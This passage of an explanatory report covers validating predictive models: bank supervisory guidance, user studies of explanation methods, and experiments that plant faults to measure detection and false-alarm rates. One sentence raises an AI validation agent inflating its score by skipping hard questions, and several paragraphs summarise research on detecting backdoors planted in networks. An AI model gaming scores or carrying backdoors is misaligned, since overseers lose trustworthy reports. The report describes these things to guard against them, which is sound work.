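| Level | Claim | Check | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Recorded race does not affect decisions | Change it for 299 randomly chosen applicants and rerun the model | Any decision changes |
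| Feature | Predicted risk does not fall as debt rises | Draw profiles for 1,000 applicants | More than 1% of the profiles fall by over 0.01 |
| Model | The new model is not much worse than the old one for any listed group | Compare both on at least 100 fresh borrowers per group | It is over 5 points less accurate for any group, and chance is an unlikely explanation |

The number 299 comes from a simple calculation. If a share $p$ of all applicants would get a different decision, the chance of seeing no changes among $n$ random applicants is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the share:

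$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) uses this formula to show that a short run of successes proves little. After 12 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure. A validator can therefore also use such a threshold to decide when she has checked enough cases.

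The record matters because correcting for false alarms requires knowing how many groups the validator examined. She should also record checks that crashed or that she abandoned. Ahmadi Achachlouei applies a strict version of this rule when scoring AI agents that help with validation, counting an agent that gives no valid answer as having missed every fault in that assignment. Otherwise an agent could improve its score by not answering hard questions.

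Fixing the claims in advance stops people from adjusting them to suit the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) recommends this for research on predictive models, but warns that researchers can still commit to a poor measure of success or to unrepresentative data. Fixed claims will also miss faults that nobody has thought of. The comparison of groups in the table would expose the 999 problem only if somebody had listed failed lookups as a group. A validator therefore still needs to explore, perhaps with the grammar as a guide. She can then turn whatever she finds into a claim and test it on borrowers she has not looked at.

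Ahmadi Achachlouei's design for bank validation comes closer to a full protocol than either language. It has a fixed sequence of steps, mandatory tests and digital fingerprints that show whether anyone has altered a record. An AI agent may propose further tests or findings but may not skip a required test or approve a model. In the demonstration, the required tests run a simple credit model on 40 inputs, including missing values, invalid values and values on either side of each boundary.

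After each round of validation, people turn new findings into required tests where they can. In one invented case, 45 borrowers in a segment defaulted when the model predicted 20. The original tests did not detect this, so the next version added a calibration check for each segment. But much of the design, including the service that would control approvals, has not been built, and the demonstration uses variants of a single made-up model.

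### The 2011 guidance for US banks

Bank supervisors formalised validation differently, by describing what banks should examine and who should do it. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, best known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Validation already existed, as *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) points out, but the guidance gave it a shared vocabulary, which made practices easier to compare across banks.

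The OCC (2011) version divides validation into three elements. Conceptual soundness covers the quality of a model's design, ongoing monitoring checks whether the model keeps working as intended, and outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what happened.

Much of the detail fits the three levels of validation. Under conceptual soundness, banks were to change inputs slightly, vary several at once and try extreme values, which are checks on cases and features. Under monitoring, they were to study cases in which staff had overruled the model, because frequent overrides can be a sign that it needs revision. They were also to benchmark the model by comparing it with other models or data. The OCC advised banks to investigate discrepancies, but noted that the benchmark could be at fault. It also warned that close agreement can give a "false degree of comfort", for the same reason that agreement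 between challengers is limited evidence.

When a model was a black box because its vendor would not reveal the code, the supervisors expected the bank to rely more on changing inputs and on benchmarking.

The 2011 guidance also included some of what the grammar lacks. Banks were to set thresholds of acceptability in advance, review each model at least once a year and reject any model whose faults were too severe to fix. Validators were generally to have no part in building the model and no stake in the result. Each bank chose its own thresholds, so the same model could pass at one bank and fail at another.

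### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

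The agencies do not use the terms instance, feature and model level, so the last column below is an interpretation:

| Part of the guidance | What it involves | Connection to the three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assessing the design, assumptions, choice of data and developers' tests | Interpretability measures mainly belong to the feature level, and benchmarking to the model level |
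| Outcomes analysis | Comparing outputs with real outcomes | Mostly overall scores, though studying outliers leads to single cases |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checking whether the model still works as products, clients or markets change | Can repeat checks from any level |
| Effective challenge | Critical analysis by objective experts | Concerns who does the checking |

The Federal Reserve text says very little about explainability. It mentions "interpretability measures" only once, names no methods and gives no advice on checking whether an explanation is faithful. It also mentions benchmarking only briefly and omits the earlier advice on interpreting agreement and disagreement.

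Effective challenge, which gets more attention, requires experts with enough knowledge to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. No grammar can supply these qualities. In the loan example, the validator's discovery would be of little use if the developers could ignore it.

The new guidance generally leaves more decisions to each bank. It still refers to the bank's own performance thresholds, but it no longer mentions an annual review or the outright rejection of a model. It also does not name sensitivity analysis, the 2011 term for checking how outputs respond to changes in inputs. This flexibility is reasonable for banks whose models differ greatly in risk, but it makes the text less useful as a procedure. A bank could benchmark loan model A against model B, find them equally accurate and reasonably believe that it had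 followed the guidance. It could still miss the failed lookups if its staff did not closely examine the data and the cases where the models disagreed.

The agencies also write that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on models or have unusually complex ones.

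Many smaller banks also answer to state regulators. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI.

### Generative AI and "Super Intelligence"

A footnote to the April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance covers other AI models, including neural networks that score loan applications. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

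The OCC went further on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, the staff who inspect banks. Following an executive order, the bulletin, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies that the agency previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities. The term covers systems whether or not they outperform people. The agency used one such system to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

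The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance still applies to other models. The framework's 16 components include testing, monitoring, human oversight and independent challenge. Examiners may judge risk by the possible consequences of a failure and by how much the system can do without a person. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

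*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the framework and lists explainability among the factors that banks may consider when classifying risk. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Searching slices of data has the same purpose. The OCC suggests that some principles of model risk management may be useful for validation, with changes for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor keeps updating.

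Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework may still influence what banks do, since they now know what examiners may ask about.

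## Do people find more faults when they see several kinds of explanation?

Dashboards and grammars of explanation are worth the effort only if people judge a model better with several kinds of explanation than with one. Some researchers have measured this by counting the faults that people found in a model, and others by counting correct judgements about single cases. Many only asked people how confident or satisfied they felt, which is easier to measure, but people can feel confident and satisfied without finding any of the model's faults.

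### Twelve patients on three screens

Baniecki and colleagues tested the idea behind their grammar with an online questionnaire that took about 45 minutes. It covered 12 patients, and a model had predicted whether each would develop acute kidney injury. Six of the predictions were wrong. For each patient, participants saw three screens and after each one said whether they thought the prediction was right, answering "definitely" or "rather" yes or no, or "I don't know".

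The first screen showed attributions from Break-down, a method like SHAP that considers only one order of the features. The second screen added a ceteris paribus profile for the feature with the largest attribution. The third added Shapley values and a profile for another feature. Throughout the questionnaire, participants could also look up the distribution of the data, the permutation importance of the features and two average curves.

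Of the 46 people who responded, 31 finished, and the researchers dropped one who had answered "I don't know" every time. Of the 31, 27 were students in the third to fifth year of a degree, although the researchers describe their target group as data science practitioners.

| Explanations on the screen | Correct answers | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Break-down attributions | 52.2% | 23.1% |
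| The same, plus one profile | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus Shapley values and another profile | 65.8% | 35.3% |

The share of correct answers rose by 13.6 percentage points overall, more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.002 or 0.004, depending on the test). Part of the rise came from a drop in "I don't know" answers, which never counted as correct, from 12.8% to 5.2%. Among the other answers, the share that was correct rose from 60% to 69%.

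Most of the improvement came with the first profile. The final screen added only 2.2 points on average. With it, the share of correct answers rose for five patients, stayed the same for four and fell for three. For one patient, the share rose from 10% to 53.3% with the first profile and then fell to 33.3%.

Participants sometimes became more confident without becoming more accurate. For another patient, only two of the 30 participants were right on the first screen and two on the second, but the number of "definitely" answers rose from six to 13, so at least 11 people were certain of a wrong answer on the second screen.

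### What else could explain the improvement?

Everyone saw the screens in the same order. By the third screen, participants had spent longer on the patient and had answered the same question twice, which might have improved their answers without any new explanation. To rule this out, the study needed a group that saw only the first screen for the same total time. It also needed a group that saw only the profile, since profiles may be better than attributions for this task.

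The choice of patients may have made the explanations look more useful than they usually are. Three experts in explainable machine learning reviewed 24 patients using all the explanations, and the researchers kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most. This made the questions less ambiguous, but validators also have to handle cases where experts interpret the explanations differently.

Few models in use are wrong half the time. If a model were wrong in about 10% of cases, and people judged both right and wrong predictions as accurately as they did on the third screen, about four in five of the predictions they rejected would be right.

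A model can also make a wrong prediction without having a fault. If the model gives a patient a 60% risk and she stays healthy, the study counts the prediction as wrong. But even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities will be wrong about 40% of such patients, and explaining its predictions cannot reveal which ones. The study therefore measured correct judgements and confidence, not whether people would find a fault like the 999 code in the loan example.

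The study also did not include a second model, so it provides no evidence about model comparison. Participants could not choose what to look at next, although guiding that choice is the grammar's main purpose. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that an open, interactive test would be desirable.

### Faults that the plots made visible

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) counted how many faults people found. They asked six data scientists what problems they often met at work, then built similar problems into a task that used census data and a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. For instance, they changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at age 38.

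Of eleven data scientists at a large technology company, six examined a readable model with a curve for each feature, and five used SHAP to examine a black box of similar accuracy. Both tools offered three kinds of explanation: a ranking of features, a plot of each feature's effect and explanations of single cases.

On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers had asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as success. Four people noticed the odd ages, but only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were separate categories with the same meaning. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw that age 38 had the strongest effect and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

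Every participant had all three kinds of explanation, so the study cannot show whether people would have found fewer faults with only one. It does show that trained people can see several complementary explanations and still miss most of the faults.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw plots but could not explore the data. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, only 18.3% rated its readiness low.

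Many people had misread the plots. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on the axis meant in explanations of single cases, and only 1.9% could for the other two kinds of plot. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, so training probably helps. People also interpreted the readable model's plots more accurately than SHAP's.

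### Better decisions or happier users?

Some experiments measure how well people do their own job with a model's help. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fraud analysts to review transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees.

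Baniecki and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that explanations improve accuracy. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but they were most accurate, and slowest, when they had only the data. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), a follow-up, tested the same three methods under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations added anything.

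Both experiments had only three analysts. The experiments measured whether analysts made correct decisions about transactions, which an analyst can do without learning anything about why the model fails. They also compared one explanation with none, so they cannot show what a second explanation would add.

*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing people several explanations. The 20 participants, half of them novices, used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. One group studied partial dependence, permutation importance and KernelSHAP one after another, and the other studied all three together. The groups' satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.38).

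With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Both groups had all three explanations, so the study tested how the explanations were presented, not how many people saw. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but the tasks were to open the dashboard and to generate, interpret and compare explanations, and none required finding a fault. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than the experts, who were more critical of how complete and detailed they were. Abarca and colleagues also conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but they had no group without explanations for comparison.

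A language model can add another view by describing a plot in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven plots, including a SHAP plot and a heat map of a circuit board. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense that they understood the model by 0.35 and their trust in its predictions by 0.26. The effects were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check.

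The study did not test whether people actually understood more, or vary whether the predictions deserved trust. Some of the text also promoted the model, because Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. The circuit-board text included a reported rise in inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% with heat maps. Reading this could increase people's trust even if they did not understand the heat map. The researchers recommend testing comprehension and error detection before using such text where mistakes have serious consequences.

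### Can a second explanation correct a misreading?

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning. A neural network had scored an application for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP attributions, a counterfactual and ceteris paribus profiles for the applicant, one at a time. From each explanation alone, they tried to say:

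- which three features had affected the score most
- whether a feature's current value had raised or lowered it
- what would happen to the score if that value increased
- what the applicant could change to get a score of 50.

No single explanation can answer all four questions. The participants generally correctly read what an explanation showed, but when it did not contain the answer, they tended to guess without realising it. All nine judged a feature's importance from the slope or shape of its profile, although a steep curve shows how the score would change, not how much the feature contributed to the current score. Seven assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important.

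The participants then saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained every answer, but this did not reliably correct their mistakes. They often stuck to the explanation they found clearest, and either used the others to confirm what they already believed or ignored them. One participant had ranked the features from the profiles, saw a similar ranking in the attributions, and took this as proof that profiles were a valid way to rank features.

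An early chatbot that answered questions by showing another explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either. The researchers therefore built one that first says why the current explanation cannot answer the question. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either attributions or profiles. Some had no chatbot, some had one that only explained these limits, and some had the full version, which also offered a suitable second explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this:

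| Help beforehand | Attributions | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers a second explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People without a chatbot finished in about 10 minutes, compared with about 16 for both chatbot groups, so the extra time may explain some of the chatbots' benefit. It cannot explain why people did better with the full version than with the limited one. The full version also improved answers to the other four questions, so people had not merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often.

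This is the best evidence from these studies that a second explanation can help. But the study measured whether people understood the explanations, and participants did not look for faults in the model. The chatbot also told people which explanation answered their question, whereas users of an ordinary dashboard have to work that out themselves.

In a much smaller study, a dashboard caused a similar confusion. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a dashboard with a chat assistant that used the same explanation methods for the same heart disease model. The study kept the answers of five people with healthcare backgrounds and excluded five others over signs of AI use or other dishonest participation. Participants were asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with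 the assistant. The dashboard showed the feature ranking for the patient next to the ranking for everyone, and all five people using it named the top feature for everyone instead.

The assistant caused a different mistake. When asked about the model behind the predictions, one person named the language model that ran the chat. Anyone who confuses the two will judge the wrong model. Most participants found the assistant easier to use and clearer than the dashboard, but typically trusted the two equally. Only five people took part, so these results are useful mainly as warnings about what can go wrong.

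### Overload and false comfort

Explanations can complement each other when they answer different questions, as attributions and profiles do. The kidney study fits this because adding a profile to attributions helped far more than adding more attributions and another profile. But the final screen may also have helped less because the easier mistakes were already gone, or because people were tired.

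Li offers a theoretical reason for using several explanations. Li proves that if a single explanation is simpler than the model, its errors can always be exposed by changing the mix of cases to give more weight to rare ones it gets wrong. This is a good reason to distrust any one explanation but a weaker reason to trust several, because a set that is still simpler than the model must also be wrong about some cases.

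More explanations also take more effort. Of the 21 participants in the kidney study who described drawbacks, 15 mentioned the extra analysis and seven said it could distract from the most important factors. Paterakis and colleagues cite an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations with more separate ideas made people slower and less satisfied. Kaur and colleagues cite another experiment in which too much information about a model led people to follow its mistakes.

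A more serious danger is that a validator will take agreement between explanations as proof. One of Kaur's participants compared average incomes by age and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" But the data contained faulty ages, so both checks reproduced the fault. The three explanations in DashAI could mislead in the same way, since all of them can run the model on impossible cases.

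A second check is useful if it could give a different result when the first is misleading. For the odd ages, that would mean asking where the values came from, or counting how many people were exactly 38. A third plot based on the same data would probably have shown the same spike.

It seems sensible to add explanations one at a time, each to answer a question the previous one raised, instead of showing them all at once. None of these studies tested this by counting the faults people found.

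## How can a validation procedure be tested on models with known faults?

A validator who finds no faults in a model usually can't tell whether the model is sound or she has missed something. If researchers plant the faults themselves, they can count the faults a validator misses and the false alarms she raises. Kaur and colleagues planted problems in a model and found that data scientists missed more than half of them.

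The detection rate is the share of faulty models that a procedure flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a procedure that flags every model has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a bank tries out a validation procedure on 40 models, half of them with planted faults. The procedure flags 18 of the 20 faulty models and 6 of the 20 sound ones. Its detection rate is 90%, its false-alarm rate is 30%, and 18 of its 24 flags are right. But faults are probably much rarer among the models that banks really use. If 5% of them are faulty, the same rates give these results for 1,000 models:

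| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Sound** | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| **All** | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 330 flags are right, or about 14%. For a detection rate $d$, a false-alarm rate $a$ and a share $p$ of faulty models, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{dp}{dp + a(1-p)}$$

The procedure is still useful, because a model it does not flag has less than a 1% chance of being faulty. But people would have to investigate about seven flags for each real fault, and they might stop taking the flags seriously.

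Twenty sound models are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. Six flags out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 54%, so the share of flags that are correct could be between 8% and 28%. Even if the procedure had flagged none of the 20, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, in which case only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

### Four planted bugs

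Two older studies of image classifiers remain useful models for this kind of experiment. In the first, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sorted bugs by whether they came from the training data, the model itself or the inputs it receives in use. They planted four bugs and examined heat maps from more than a dozen attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP:

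| Bug | How the researchers planted it | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | They put every bird against a sky and every dog in front of bamboo | The background stood out, as it should |
| Wrong labels | They swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Heat maps for mislabelled images looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Lost weights | They reset parts of a trained network to random values | With some methods, the heat maps hardly changed |
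| Unfamiliar inputs | They gave networks a kind of image absent from their training data | Some heat maps looked like those from a network trained on such images |

A model may not learn a shortcut that is put into its data, so the researchers tested the network on backgrounds without animals. It labeled sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" 97% of the time.

Fifty-four people, most with some experience of machine learning, then acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw images, predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. The sound model got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the method. Testers clearly rejected the models with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. They were less sure about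 the model with the shortcut, which got median ratings of 2 or 3, and some recommended it.

Anyone who knows dog breeds can spot a wrong prediction without a heat map. Heat maps should have helped most with the shortcut bug, because the model's predictions could be right for a bad reason. Most testers noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but many did not consider this a reason to reject the model. Every tester had heat maps, so the study cannot show how much worse people would have done without them.

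### A shortcut nobody mentioned

The testers in that study could easily find the shortcut because the heat maps came from images that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made the task harder in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and marked one class in each dataset with a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

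To confirm each fault, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They called a network faulty if this moved more than 85% of the images to the class associated with the signal, and sound if every signal moved fewer than 10%.

The researchers scored the similarity between heat maps, with 1 meaning identical. When faulty networks were given tagged hand X-rays, their heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But heat maps from sound networks, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. A validator could therefore see the tag highlighted and wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on it. The heat maps mostly failed to highlight the blurred background, scoring only 0.13 to 0.21 for the faulty networks.

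Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept the user supplies, so it can reveal a tag only if the user thinks to test for tags. Influence functions list the training images that most affected a prediction, and they help only if the user picks an image with the tag and notices that the listed images have it too.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for deployment. About half the participants had trained a model before. One group knew that there might be misleading signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely":

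| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the faulty models. This is a strict standard, since heat maps and TCAV did lower the median rating of the faulty model by a point compared with the sound one, which might be enough to make a careful validator look further. The sound models matter because a method can make people more suspicious without helping them tell faulty models from sound ones. Influence functions, for example, lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 but did the same to the sound model.

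*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This can show that an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but a validator usually has no fault-free version of her model to compare with, and she might not recognise the trace.

### Are the sound models really sound?

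Recent experiments have added better ways of counting false alarms. *torchtest2* (2026) tests a tool that checks neural networks for bugs. An alarm counts as a detection only if the network did not set it off before the researchers added the bug. One planted "bug" changes nothing, so its detection rate should be zero. The researchers also measure false alarms on networks they did not use to improve the tool. They plant many bugs in each network, so they do not treat the results as independent. A thousand bugs in ten networks provide much less evidence about other networks than one bug in each of a thousand networks would.

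A false-alarm rate can also depend on how varied the sound models in the test are. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to detect backdoors, hidden responses to a trigger that an attacker has chosen. The method needs the network's weights, so it would not work on a black box, but black-box procedures can have the same problem. The researchers first measured false alarms on models trained with a single recipe. When they varied the recipe, the method flagged 2 of 6 clean models, both trained more slowly than usual. A correction removed both false alarms and still caught all 50 models with backdoors. However, with only six clean models, a method that flags none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

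Sometimes it is unclear whether a flag on a sound model is a mistake. In the US research programme TrojAI, teams built detectors for planted backdoors and tested them on models with and without backdoors. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), in most rounds 4–14% of the clean models were flagged by the teams' detectors at least half the time. The report treats these models as candidates for a "natural vulnerability", a weakness that nobody planted. If some of them do have one, those flags were correct. In such an experiment, "sound" can only mean that a model lacks the planted fault, so researchers should examine any clean model that several procedures flag.

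Another detector, in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), found 79% of shortcuts planted in data such as sensor readings and raised no false alarms. This is a better balance between detection and false alarms than in the bank example, but the detector needs access to the network's gradients and checks for only one kind of fault.

### Data with a known structure

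Some researchers test explanation methods on synthetic data so that they know in advance which features matter. But Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that "ground truth" can refer to the data or to the model. Suppose a researcher generates loan data in which default depends on income and debt, but the model learns to use only debt. An explanation that leaves out income would then misdescribe the data but correctly describe the model, which is what a validator needs to know about.

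*IMEX* (Massi, 2026), a company paper, uses the first kind of truth. It tests an importance score called PCS, which measures how much a prediction changes when a feature is removed, against an older method, INVASE, on three invented datasets about shoppers and petrol stations. Across 12 prediction tasks, PCS picked out 30 true connections for at least some cases, while INVASE picked out 13, all of which PCS also found. However, INVASE had the higher score on 12 of those 13, so it was generally more reliable on the connections it did find.

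The distinction between data and model matters for these datasets. Spending on promotions depended on household size, number of purchases and total spending, but its correlation with household size alone was 0.98, so a good model could almost ignore the other two features. An explanation that named only household size would then be faithful to the model, but the test would count the other two features as misses.

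The results also don't show how often the method raises false alarms on features that have no connection to the outcome. Massi scores each feature with F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true connections found. An unconnected feature has no true connections to find, so it scores zero whether the method ignores it or flags it every time. Massi also proposes a score for combinations of features but has not yet tested it.

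One way to know how a model truly behaves is to build it by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this with small neural networks, each with one known behaviour. In one, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of another feature, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. In another, a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would. If an attribution is wrong for such a network, training cannot be the cause. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in a popular software library's implementation of an explanation method. But a method that passes on these small networks may still fail on a model with hundreds of features.

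Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use trained models and measure the true effect of part of an input by removing it and recording how much the output changes. They use synthetic data in which removal does not create impossible cases. They report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested.

This definition of the truth is reasonable, but it can favor some explanation methods over others. In the earlier two-feature SHAP example, removing *a* from the full case lowers the predicted risk by 0.25 and removing *b* lowers it by 0.20, but their Shapley values are 0.175 and 0.125. A test based on removal could count these Shapley values as errors even though SHAP calculated them correctly.

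### Tests without a right answer

With real data, researchers usually do not know the right explanation, or even the right prediction. Metamorphic testing requires neither, because it checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, as in the earlier check that a new reference number leaves an applicant's result unchanged. If the relation does not hold, something needs attention. Passing is weaker evidence, because a model that gives every applicant a risk of 0.30 would also pass.

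Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, apply the idea to explanations. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for the quality of red wines. They then explained 50 cases from each dataset with SHAP and LIME, changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount and checked five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed:

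| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-ranked feature affects the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
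| Changing a feature with almost no attribution has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features affect the prediction in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions would break the first relation about half the time, so both methods did much better than chance. The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order.

The third relation matters most for comparing models. When SHAP gave two models different top features, the models' sensitivity to those features usually did not differ as the explanations suggested. If explanations rank income first for model A and debt first for model B, a validator should therefore change both features and rerun both models before accepting the difference. SHAP gave the two models different top features in only 10–12% of comparisons, and LIME did so in at most 3%. LIME may have ranked the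 same feature first for both models because it was the most important one in both, or because LIME tends to obscure differences between models.

As Spieker and colleagues say, a broken relation does not prove that an explanation is wrong. Suppose a model's predicted risk jumps once debt passes 10,000 and stays level after that. For an applicant who owes 50,000, SHAP would rightly give debt a large attribution, yet adding or subtracting a little debt would not change the prediction. The first relation could therefore fail even though the explanation was correct. The changed inputs can also be unrealistic. Since the researchers planted no faults, their percentages are neither detection rates nor false-alarm rates. Measuring those rates would require checking the same relations on models known to be faulty or sound.

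### How people check explanations now

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that few people test their explanation methods this thoroughly. In all, 43 researchers and practitioners answered, about two-thirds of them from academia. The 34 whose answers appear earlier in this report had used post-hoc explanations, while the other nine had used only models that people can read directly. People could give more than one answer about how they had checked that their explanations were correct:

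| Check | Post-hoc explanations (34) | Readable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 55.6% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% | 44.4% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% | 0% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| Did not check, but the explanations fitted expectations | 14.7% | 0% |
| Did not check, and was unsure | 8.8% | 0% |

Judging explanations by whether experts agree with them is the most common check, but it is a poor one for validation. Someone who uses it would reject a faithful account of the asthma pattern because that account reveals the fault.

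Published research has a similar gap. In a 2026 paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful, but only 11% included a user study. The team argues that tests should measure whether explanations help people do a particular task. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and buggy models, but Moshkovitz and colleagues still list standard benchmarks among the field's open problems.

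### An experiment on all three levels

To find out whether combining instance, feature and model checks helps, an experimenter could randomly divide validators into eight groups. One would see only the models' overall scores. Three would also have one level of checks, three would have two, and the last would have all three. Everyone would get the same amount of time per model, so an extra level would take time away from the others, and the full combination could do worse than a good pair.

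The models would need several kinds of fault, chosen so that no single level has an advantage throughout:

| Planted fault in a loan model | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model treats 999, the code for a failed lookup, as a long clean record | Comparison with a model that handles the code properly |
| A bug stops income from reaching the model | Profiles for income, which would all be flat |
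| Recorded race changes the decision for a few applicants near the cut-off | Changing race in single cases |
| Many of one branch's borrowers have the wrong outcome on record | Possibly none, if the challenger learned from the same records |

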